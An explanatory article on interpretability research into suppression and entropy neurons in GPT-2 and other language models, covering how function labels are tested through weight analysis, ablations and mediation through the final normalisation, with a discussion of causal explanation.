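# Suppression neurons and entropy neurons in language models: testing the claims about what they do

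## What these neurons are and what a function label claims

Suppression neurons and entropy neurons are two kinds of unit in the last layers of transformer language models, the type of neural network behind nearly every current chatbot. Researchers named them for how each seems to change the model's prediction of the next word. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a group of related words, such as years. An entropy neuron makes the whole prediction less certain while hardly favouring any word over another. The work that introduced the names used small open models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019).

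Both names are function labels, short statements of what a component does. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, produces many of them. "An entropy neuron lowered the model's confidence" may explain why a model hedges or fails to give an answer it seemed to have. But the evidence for such a label can be anything from a single matrix multiplication to a long experiment on ordinary text, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording.

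### From the residual stream to a probability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2 Small) a probability of coming next. Each position has a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The attention heads in a layer bring in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block works on each position separately.

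A neuron here means one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream (after a normalisation step) and passes the sum through a fixed curve to get a single number, its activation $n_i$. GPT-2's curve, GeLU, leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies its output weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ by the activation and adds the product, $n_i\mathbf{w}_i$, to the residual stream. Because $\mathbf{w}_i$ is fixed after training, the neuron can push the residual stream only along one line, and the input text determines how strongly it pushes.

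Three steps remain after the last layer. The final normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{x})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{x}) + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. (A learned rescaling and offset follow, which analysts usually fold into the next matrix. LLaMA models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.) Next the unembedding, a matrix $\mathbf{W}_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns the normalised vector into one score per token, the logits. Finally the softmax turns logits into probabilities, $p_t = e^{\ell_t} / \sum_s e^{\ell_s}$.

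Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, while dividing every logit by the same number greater than one keeps the ranking but spreads the probability out. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy, $H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$, measures this spread. It rises from 0.44 to 0.83 in the example, and it would be zero if one token had all the probability.

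A neuron in the last layer can change the prediction in two ways. It can turn the residual stream towards or away from the unembedding rows of particular tokens, which changes their logits directly. It can also lengthen the residual stream vector, so that the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and the logits shrink together.

### The two labels

The suppression label belongs with the first of those routes. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-style models that differed only in the random seed used for training. They multiplied the unembedding by each neuron's output vector, $\mathbf{W}_U\mathbf{w}_i$, which approximates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. One neuron lowers the logits of year tokens, the whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, and leaves most other logits roughly unchanged. Neurons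 that promote a set of tokens become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end.

Work on entropy neurons began with a puzzling result in the same paper. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has very large weights, although training penalised large weights and the neuron's direct effect on the logits varies less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains this through the unembedding's effective null space, the directions of the residual stream that the unembedding maps to almost nothing. Its main example, neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer), writes almost entirely into this null space. This has little direct effect on the logits, but it lengthens the residual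 stream vector, so normalisation scales down the components that do affect them. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency.

### Five claims inside one label

Saying that a neuron "suppresses years" may be a claim about what it writes to the residual stream, what altering it does, what path that effect takes, how the model uses it, or what purpose training produced it for. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a neuron when another is false.

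Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output vector shows which logits the neuron would lower. This uses only the weights and doesn't require running the model on any text, so the result doesn't depend on how often the neuron activates. The calculation also leaves out the normalisation. For an entropy neuron the product is close to zero, and Stolfo and colleagues point out that the standard method of reading off direct logit effects would have missed the mechanism.

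An effect claim depends on an intervention, in which the model is run with and without the neuron altered, and on the measure used to compare the two runs. Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages across 25,600 tokens of C4, a corpus of web text. They then averaged the absolute change in the model's loss, which is the negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token. This is a reasonable way to find neurons that matter, but a neuron that helps on half the tokens and hurts on the other half scores as high as one that always helps.

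Altering a last-layer neuron changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream, and either change could lower the model's confidence. To tell which change is responsible, an experimenter alters the neuron while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. If the effect mostly disappears, it came through the divisor, as the entropy label requires. If the neuron suppresses years, however, the drop in the year logits should remain.

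Most of the difficulty lies in showing that the model uses a neuron for the function its label names. Setting a neuron's activation artificially can produce effects that the neuron doesn't have in normal operation. Gurnee and colleagues found that entropy rose as they increased the activation of neuron 945, but they warned that this does not show that the model uses the neuron as a general uncertainty mechanism. They also noticed cases where raising the activation lowered entropy. A claim about use needs evidence from the activations that occur on ordinary text. These activations have to vary in the situations the label would lead one to expect, and this variation has to make the expected difference to the output. For suppression neurons, Gurnee and colleagues report some initial evidence of this kind. The neurons activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress.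 This seems odd at first, but they guess that a year-suppressing neuron activates when a year is plausible but not certain. The correlation fits that guess, but on its own it doesn't show how much the neuron's activity contributes to the prediction.

A label can also claim that a neuron has a purpose, which is a claim about training. The usual argument is that weight decay penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them must be useful. This doesn't show what the neuron is useful for. Most of the high-norm neurons that Gurnee and colleagues looked at responded to the marker at the start of a text. They also raise the possibility that some of the near-duplicate neurons they found helped earlier in training but no longer do, so a neuron could have had a purpose without being useful now.

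Changing how a model is trained gives better evidence about why a neuron exists. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that were identical except that one was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly sets parts of the vector to zero. The dropout version's unembedding matrix had a more pronounced null space, so they suggest that dropout may encourage entropy neurons, but their comparison did not count the entropy neurons in the two models. If they are right, these neurons exist partly because of a training technique that has no obvious connection with confidence.

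### How "regulates confidence" slides

Suppose an experimenter replaces the activation of neuron 11.2378 with its average and entropy changes. "This neuron affects entropy" is a fair report of that result. "This neuron controls the model's confidence" sounds like the same report in plainer words, and "the model uses this neuron to regulate its confidence" sounds like a slightly fuller version, but it makes a claim about use as well as effect. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature because its output depends on how warm the room already is, whereas a heater stuck on full only affects the temperature. Stolfo and colleagues go a step further in stating their first contribution, that "models have dedicated circuitry to calibrate their confidence". "Dedicated" implies a purpose, and "calibrate" implies that the adjustment brings the model's probabilities closer to how often it is right.

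The paper does have evidence that the model uses these neurons to regulate confidence, including a case study on repeated text, and it separates effect from path much better than most. Even so, one of its findings shows how easily a neuron's effect can be mistaken for its function. The paper reports that neurons that lower confidence make the loss worse where the model was right and better where it was wrong. Hedging could produce this pattern, but so could a neuron stuck at one high value, because slightly flattening any prediction raises the loss whenever the top-ranked token was correct and lowers it whenever the correct token's logit was below the model's probability-weighted average logit. To show regulation, one needs evidence that the activation is higher where the model would otherwise have been too sure.

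The word "confidence" is also ambiguous. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a precise definition and rely on proxies such as entropy. Entropy can be high because the model doesn't have the answer, or because it has the answer and could begin the sentence in several ways. An experiment on next-token entropy can't distinguish these cases, but most readers will take "confidence" to mean confidence in the answer.

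### Ways of altering a neuron

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution, and it can be done in several ways. Zero ablation sets the activation $n_i$ to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average $\bar{n}_i$ over a reference dataset, which changes the residual stream by $(\bar{n}_i - n_i)\mathbf{w}_i$ and tests whether the variation in the activation matters. The two methods can give very different results. Before these units were called entropy neurons, Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov speculated that they add a constant bias to the residual stream. If a neuron did exactly that, zero ablation would remove the bias and might do a lot of damage, while mean ablation would change nothing.

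Clipped ablation sets a neuron's activation to its mean only where it exceeds the mean, which isolates what the neuron does when it is unusually active. Fixing an activation means setting it to a chosen value on every input, often repeating this for a range of values. This gives a clear dose-response curve but risks pushing the model into states that no real text would produce.

Freezing a downstream quantity, such as the normalisation's divisor, means holding it at the value it had in the unaltered run while the neuron changes. The total effect of an ablation is the whole change in output. The direct effect is the part that remains when the path through the frozen quantity is blocked, so what counts as direct depends on which path that is.

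An interchange intervention runs the model on one input, the base, but sets the neuron's activation to the value it had on another input, the source. The neuron therefore gets a value that it actually takes on a real input. The experimenter also has to predict what the swap should do from the differences between the two inputs, which makes a vague label hard to defend. Causal abstraction is the formal theory of such predictions.

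### When does altering something explain anything?

All of these experiments assume that we learn about causes by changing them. The philosopher James Woodward has developed this idea in the most detail, under the name interventionism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change to the candidate cause, meaning that any change in the effect comes only through that cause. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings a storm. Moving the needle by hand brings no storm, so the needle is not a cause. Giving a drug in a trial without a placebo is not surgical, because the act of giving the pill may help the patient even if the drug does nothing. An experimenter can easily make a surgical change to a neuron in software by overwriting one number and leaving everything before it untouched.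 But nobody knows which numbers to overwrite to make a surgical change to "the model's uncertainty".

Under the minimal condition for causation in Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), X causes Y in given circumstances if some intervention that changes the value of X would change Y. Almost any last-layer neuron causes the model's entropy in this sense, because altering the neuron will shift entropy by some amount. A good explanation differs from a merely true causal claim in how many questions it answers of the form "what if things had been different?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with falling bodies. Galileo's law gives the speed of a fall near the ground, while Newton's explains more because it also gives the speed if the Earth were heavier or the body much further up.

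Critics have objected that, by this test, the most detailed description always wins, since physics can answer every question that economics can, and more. The objection is especially strong for a neural network, whose complete "physics" is a file of weights that anyone can download. Woodward replies that an explanation has to show the dependence, not just make the answer derivable in principle. Richard Feynman helped create the theory that describes electrons, but said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. Similarly, the weights of GPT-2 Small determine every prediction it makes but don't show what a given prediction depends on. A function label is meant to show that, which makes labels worth having and testing.

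Woodward's further criteria, stability and specificity, apply fairly directly to neurons. A relation is stable if it still holds when background conditions change. The cases where more activation meant less entropy count against the stability of the entropy label for neuron 945, though how much depends on how common they are. A relation is specific if the cause has few other effects and gives fine control over the effect in question. A year neuron that also lowered the logits of half the place names in the vocabulary would still suppress years, but the label would leave out much of what the neuron does.

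A function label should describe what a neuron does at the right level of detail, which Woodward calls proportionality. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red. "The scarlet target made it peck" is true but omits that a crimson one would have worked too. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, a commentary on this idea, quotes a later version in which the better description is the one that avoids both falsity and omission. For a neuron that suppresses years, "suppresses 1970" omits the other years, and "suppresses numbers" is false if 12 and 5,000 are unaffected. For an entropy neuron, the question is whether "regulates confidence" is the right level of detail, or whether a narrower label, such as "lowers confidence on repeated text", covers everything the experiments found.

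On this view, finding the same thing in more places does not deepen an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a hypothetical neural circuit, known from one kind of animal, that is then found in many others. Biologists would learn that their account applies more widely, but they would learn nothing new about what the original circuit's behaviour depends on. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. That makes it much less likely that neuron 11.2378 is a fluke of one training run, but only experiments on GPT-2 Small can show what the neuron does in that model, and when.

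## Picking candidate neurons from their weights

GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, too many to study individually by experiment. Researchers therefore start by searching the weights, which takes a few matrix multiplications and doesn't require running the model on any text. Neurons found this way are only candidates for further testing.

### Reading token effects from the shape of a distribution

Multiplying the unembedding by a neuron's output vector gives one number per vocabulary token, or 50,257 per neuron. Gurnee and colleagues summarised each neuron's numbers with three statistics. Variance measures how spread out the numbers are. Skew is positive if the longer tail is on the high side and negative if it is on the low side. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme values, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

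A prediction neuron, which raises the logits of a small set of tokens, has high kurtosis and positive skew, while a suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew. Gurnee and colleagues also describe partition neurons, which raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. High variance distinguishes these neurons. One of them raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others, so it affects whether the model starts a new word.

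To see why the statistics work, suppose a neuron lowers the logits of 350 year tokens by one unit each and leaves the other 49,907 unchanged. The skew is then about −12 and the kurtosis about 142. If the neuron instead lowered half the vocabulary by one unit, the skew would be 0 and the kurtosis would be 1, the smallest possible value, so kurtosis isn't useful for finding partition neurons. Real neurons also slightly change the logits of all the other tokens, which greatly lowers the kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis cut-off of 10 in one of their counts.

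These statistics would come out the same for 350 random tokens as for 350 years. To check that the affected tokens belong together, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, each for a property such as containing a digit or being all capitals. Each test splits the vocabulary by the property and measures how much of the variance disappears:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(\mathbf{v}\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(\mathbf{v})}$$

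Here $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of logit effects, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the property, and $\beta$ is the fraction of tokens that have it. A score of 1 means the property explains all the differences in logit effect between tokens, and a score near 0 means it explains almost none. The method can only find properties that somebody thought to test. A neuron with high kurtosis that fails every test may suppress unrelated tokens, or it may suppress a coherent set that nobody wrote a test for.

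The rule about skew also assumes that an active neuron has a positive activation. This is a safe assumption for GPT-2, because GeLU never goes far below zero. Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, compute each activation by multiplying two numbers, and the product can be strongly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect on every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the token "John" through negative activations, so the vector it contributes points opposite to its output weights. Anyone who applied the GPT-2 rule to those weights would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John". In models of this type, the search must also take into account the sign of the activation on real text.

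### Where suppression neurons are

Gurnee and colleagues computed these statistics for every neuron in their five GPT2-medium models and found the late switch from prediction neurons to suppression neurons at about the same depth in all five. They repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, because the pattern might have been a by-product of GPT-2 using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The results were largely the same. Mor Geva and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that feed-forward layers build up a prediction by promoting concepts. The late suppression neurons suggest that the last layers also build the prediction by suppressing tokens.

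Where to look is less clear in a looped model, which sends the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, studied four such models and found that each loop often repeats the stages an ordinary model goes through once, the last of which refines the next-token prediction. The match was good for Ouro, which was trained with loops from the start, but poor for Huginn-0125. If suppression belongs to the refining stage, the same suppression neurons in Ouro should act near the end of every loop. The product with the unembedding would describe their direct effect only on the final pass. In a Llama model converted to use loops, the ordinary layers after the loop handle the final stage, so that would be the natural place to search.

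### Do the same neurons appear in other training runs?

A candidate is more interesting if it reappears in a model trained from a different seed. Checking this by comparing activations requires running the models. Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found, for each neuron in one model, the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the four others. Some correlation is inevitable with thousands of neurons to choose from, so they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation available after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer together. They called a neuron universal if its correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5 on average, though they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

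In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, or slightly more than 1%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. It's unclear why GPT-2 Small's share is so much higher. Larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M are similar in size, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons, so these labels fit the most reproducible late neurons well. But only about one neuron in 80 in GPT2-medium is universal, and the clean examples in papers tend to come from this small group. Those examples are therefore a poor guide to how well a typical late neuron would fit any label.

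In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They used five copies of GPT-2 Small, saved after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, and a smaller sample of 5 million tokens. The universal share rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, rising to more than 90% in the last two layers. Universal neurons in the last layers therefore seem to become universal by the first quarter of training and remain so. Some of them could still be leftovers that no longer do anything useful, because a leftover would persist too.

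Nandan and colleagues also set the universal neurons' activations to zero and found that the model's predictions changed a lot, whereas doing the same to non-universal neurons changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe as they describe it, because they write that they ablated all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. A control group of the same size as the universal group would be easier to interpret. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the experiment is weak evidence that those in late layers matter.

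### Searching for entropy neurons

Entropy neurons need a different search, because their product with the unembedding has no tail of extreme values. According to Stolfo and colleagues, Katz and Belinkov first noticed these neurons in 2023, in GPT-2, as having large weights but little interaction with the unembedding. Gurnee and colleagues found them independently by ranking neurons by weight norm, the length of a neuron's weight vectors. Neuron 945 of GPT2-medium ranked 15th, and its low logit variance set it apart from the other neurons near the top.

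They then found a partner for it, neuron 2882 in layer 22. The two output vectors point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising the partner's activation lowers entropy on average. GPT2-medium's last layer is layer 23, so a search of the last layer alone would miss this neuron. Later work has mostly accepted that limitation, because a neuron in the last layer can affect the output only through the final normalisation and the unembedding, which makes its effects much easier to trace.

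Stolfo and colleagues turned the low-variance observation into a measure called LogitVar:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(\mathbf{w}_i) = \mathrm{Var}_t\left(\frac{\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_i}{\|\mathbf{u}_t\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the unembedding row for token $t$. Each term is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and one token's row, and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. They use variance because an equal addition to every logit has no effect on the probabilities. Dividing by the lengths means that LogitVar is the same for a neuron with tiny weights as for one with huge weights pointing the same way. That is why Stolfo and colleagues also required a high norm, and the two criteria together gave them six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small.

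Their second measure uses the singular value decomposition, $\mathbf{W}_U = \mathbf{U}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^T$. This splits the residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions, the columns of $\mathbf{V}$, and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the unembedding stretches it. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values fall sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues took the last 12 directions, $\mathbf{V}_0$, as the effective null space and computed how much of each neuron's output vector lies in it:

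$$\rho_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{V}_0^T\mathbf{w}_i\|}{\|\mathbf{w}_i\|}$$

A neuron that writes only into the null space has $\rho = 1$, while a random direction in 768 dimensions would score about $\sqrt{12/768}$, or 0.125. For LLaMA2 7B, the null space is taken to be the last 40 directions, about 1% of the total, and a random direction would score about 0.1. Including more directions can only raise $\rho$, so a value of 0.6 may mean different things in different models.

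LogitVar and $\rho$ are related but not equivalent. If a neuron writes almost entirely into the null space, its cosine similarities are all close to zero, and so is their variance. But a low LogitVar doesn't imply that a neuron writes into the null space. A vector with the same moderate cosine similarity to every token's row would have a LogitVar of zero while lying mostly outside the null space. It would also change some tokens' logits more than others, because the same cosine similarity produces a larger logit change for a token with a longer row.

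### The criteria pick different neurons

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in larger models. They found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ have lower weight norms than the other neurons, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2, so they ignored norm and selected on the other two measures. In Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters, this gave them 12 neurons in the last layer, fewer than two in every thousand of that layer's neurons.

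| Work | Model | How it chose entropy neurons | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-medium | High norm and lowest logit variance, then a search for an opposite vector | 2 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | High norm and low LogitVar | 6 |
| Tighidet and colleagues | Phi-1.5 | Low LogitVar and high $\rho$, whatever the norm | 12 |

Dropping the norm criterion changes what the label implies, because the argument from weight decay no longer applies to the Llama-3-8B neurons. Size also matters for the proposed mechanism, in which the neuron changes the length of the residual stream. A neuron that writes at right angles to the residual stream has to add a vector about 46% as long as the stream to make it 10% longer. A shorter vector is enough if the stream already has a large component in the same direction. The vector's length is the neuron's activation times its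 weight norm, so large activations could make up for small weights, but the weights alone don't show whether they do. A neuron in Llama-3-8B might therefore have a very high $\rho$ and almost no influence on entropy.

All this makes it risky to combine results from different papers. If entropy neurons behaved differently in GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, the models might differ, or the two searches might have found different kinds of neuron. Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of ablating one neuron at a time, while Tighidet and colleagues ablated their whole set together, so their result depends on how many neurons they included. They chose "the fewest neurons with strong characteristics", and another team could reasonably apply that rule and get a different list.

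The best remedy is to avoid the cut-off, as Stolfo and colleagues did in one analysis by plotting $\rho$ for every neuron in the last layer against a measure of the neuron's effect on the output. The plot shows whether the effect grows with $\rho$ or depends on a few hand-picked cases. Papers that need a list could at least report norm, LogitVar and $\rho$ for each neuron on it.

### Is a single neuron the right thing to label?

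For several years, much of the field thought that labelling neurons was a mistake. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, ideally with one meaning each. Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does.

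Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped make the original case for polysemantic neurons and now thinks he misread the evidence. He argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

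The older models in which researchers first described suppression and entropy neurons seem to have a smaller share of neurons with one main meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports Cammarata's figure of about 70% for a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. That is far above the 1.7% that his team at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, but the tools and the standard of success have both changed since then.

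The main dispute is over what counts as "one job". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of both the Gurnee and the Stolfo papers, thinks Cammarata defines it too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on where one draws the line, particularly for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This is a reason to worry less about the weak activations, though the paper also reports that some neurons really are polysemantic.

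This evidence is more reassuring for suppression neurons than for entropy neurons. A neuron that suppresses years plausibly has most of its effect through occasional strong activations, when the next token could well be a year. An entropy neuron might instead make small adjustments on nearly every token, and then its strongest activations would be a misleading sample. An average over all the neurons in a model can't show whether entropy neurons behave this way, because there are perhaps only a dozen of them per layer.

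The debate about polysemantic neurons has also been mainly about what makes a neuron activate, whereas "suppresses years" describes what a neuron writes. Shone and Dunlap's results are more relevant because they examined outputs. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron activates for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs make it look like a mixture, but it adds the same token in both cases. A suppression neuron could likewise have a coherent output and unrelated triggers, and its label would describe the output accurately but leave out the triggers.

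A single neuron can be too small a unit to explain a prediction, even when it is easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found many prediction and suppression neurons for the same class of tokens, and they suggest that the model combines these into a more reliable estimate than any one of them could give. If so, the probability the model assigns to a year depends on the combined effect of its year neurons. Ablating one might change little even if the group is essential, so an experimenter should ablate the year neurons together as well as one by one.

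The same applies to entropy neurons, and the group may include components other than neurons. The final normalisation depends on the length of the whole residual stream, and any component in any layer can write into the null space. The natural unit may be the few null-space directions, with neuron 11.2378 as one of several components that write to them.

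## Testing whether entropy neurons act through the final normalisation

A neuron with a high $\rho$ writes mostly in directions that have little direct effect on the logits. It can affect the prediction only if it lengthens the residual stream and the final normalisation then shrinks the logits. A short calculation shows when this happens.

### The mechanism by hand

Suppose a residual vector has length 10, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the normalised vector gives logits of 6, 4 and 2. These are the logits of the earlier example (4, 2 and 0) with 2 added to each, so the entropy is again 0.44 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). A neuron then adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the residual vector, in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. By Pythagoras, the new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2}$, or about 14.1.

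When its input has zero mean, LayerNorm divides by a number proportional to the input's length, so the part of the input that affects the logits shrinks to 10/14.1, or 0.71, of its former size. The logits become 4.2, 2.8 and 1.4, which leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but raises the entropy to 0.66 nats.

Real neurons rarely write at exact right angles to the rest of the residual stream. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual vector without the neuron's contribution, $a$ the neuron's activation and $\mathbf{w}$ its output vector, the squared length is

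$$\|\mathbf{r} + a\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 + 2a\,(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w}) + a^2\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

The last term can only add length, but the middle term subtracts it when the activation is positive and $\mathbf{r}$ points partly against $\mathbf{w}$. Raising the activation then shortens the vector until $a$ reaches $-(\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{w})/\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$, and lengthens it after that.

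For example, suppose the residual vector still has length 10 and still gives logits of 6, 4 and 2, but has a component of −6 along the neuron's null direction. With $\|\mathbf{w}\| = 1$, the neuron has these effects:

| Activation | Component along the null direction | Length | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 10 | 12.8 | 0.60 |

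The same neuron lowers entropy over the first part of its range and raises it over the rest, although its weights never change.

This may explain why Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 2882 in layer 22 of GPT2-medium, which writes in almost the opposite direction to neuron 945, lowers entropy on average. If the residual stream usually has a positive component along neuron 945's output vector, neuron 945 adds to that component and neuron 2882 cancels part of it. Raising neuron 2882's activation did reduce the normalisation's divisor, as this explanation requires. A negative component on some tokens could also explain the occasional cases they saw where raising neuron 945's activation lowered entropy.

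Gurnee and colleagues suggest only that the true mechanism may be more complicated. Another possible explanation is the learned offset that GPT-2's LayerNorm adds after the division. The offset's contribution to the logits doesn't shrink when the divisor grows, so a very large divisor would leave only the fixed prediction that the offset gives by itself, which need not be uniform. If the model was already less certain than that prediction on some token, a larger divisor could lower entropy. Recording the divisor in the odd cases would help to tell the explanations apart, because it should fall under the first explanation and rise under this one.

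### Separating the two routes

Gurnee and colleagues fixed neuron 945's activation at increasingly high values and found that the divisor rose steeply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. They compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, but left out any in the top tenth by weight norm. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether other neurons with large weights would raise the divisor as much. It also doesn't show how much of the change in the prediction came through the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues set out to measure that share.

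Their method is a form of causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect according to the path it takes. They run the model on ordinary text and record the final residual vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the loss at each token. Mean ablation of neuron $i$ turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a new vector, $\mathbf{x}^{-i}$. Only the normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer, so passing $\mathbf{x}^{-i}$ through those two steps gives the new loss. The total effect, TE, is the absolute change in loss, averaged over tokens. Next they repeat the calculation with the same ablated vector, but divide by the standard deviation of the original $\mathbf{x}$. The average absolute change that remains is the direct effect, DE. The fraction of the neuron's effect that depends on the divisor is

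$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}(i)}{\mathrm{TE}(i)}$$

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.10 on average, but by only 0.02 when the divisor is frozen, the fraction is 0.8. The ideal neuron in the first example would score 1, because freezing the divisor keeps the logits at 6, 4 and 2. A neuron that lowers the year logits by changing the direction of the residual vector would score close to 0.

Stolfo and colleagues wanted neurons whose direct effect is small, so they decided against measuring the effect through the divisor on its own. A neuron with large weights that strongly boosts one token also lengthens the residual vector, so it would have a large effect through the divisor as well as a large direct effect.

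The formula doesn't give a true percentage, because the two routes can change the loss in opposite directions. Suppose the direct route raises the loss by 0.05 on every token and the divisor lowers it by 0.04. The total effect is 0.01, the direct effect is 0.05, and the formula gives a fraction of −4. The fraction also doesn't reflect the size of the total effect, so a neuron with almost no influence can score 0.8. For this reason, the total effect should be reported alongside the score.

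How the weights are prepared also affects which directions count as null. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so a neuron that adds the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream changes neither LayerNorm's output nor its divisor. Stolfo and colleagues removed this component from every output vector because it inflates the weight norms. They also centred the unembedding to make each direction's average effect over the vocabulary zero, so a direction that raises every logit equally counts as null.

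### What the test found

In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues compared their six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons, using 100 sequences of 256 tokens. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed a lot, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small part of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest fraction of their effect through the divisor. This last result is good evidence for the proposed path, because it doesn't depend on how the researchers chose the six neurons.

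The weights also suggest that entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. The unembedding matrix's singular values drop sharply near the 755th, and all six neurons write almost exclusively to the directions beyond that drop. The drop is odd, because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257 and so has room to keep all 768 directions distinct. Stolfo and colleagues write that the model "deliberately limits its representational power", but singular values can't show that the limit is deliberate.

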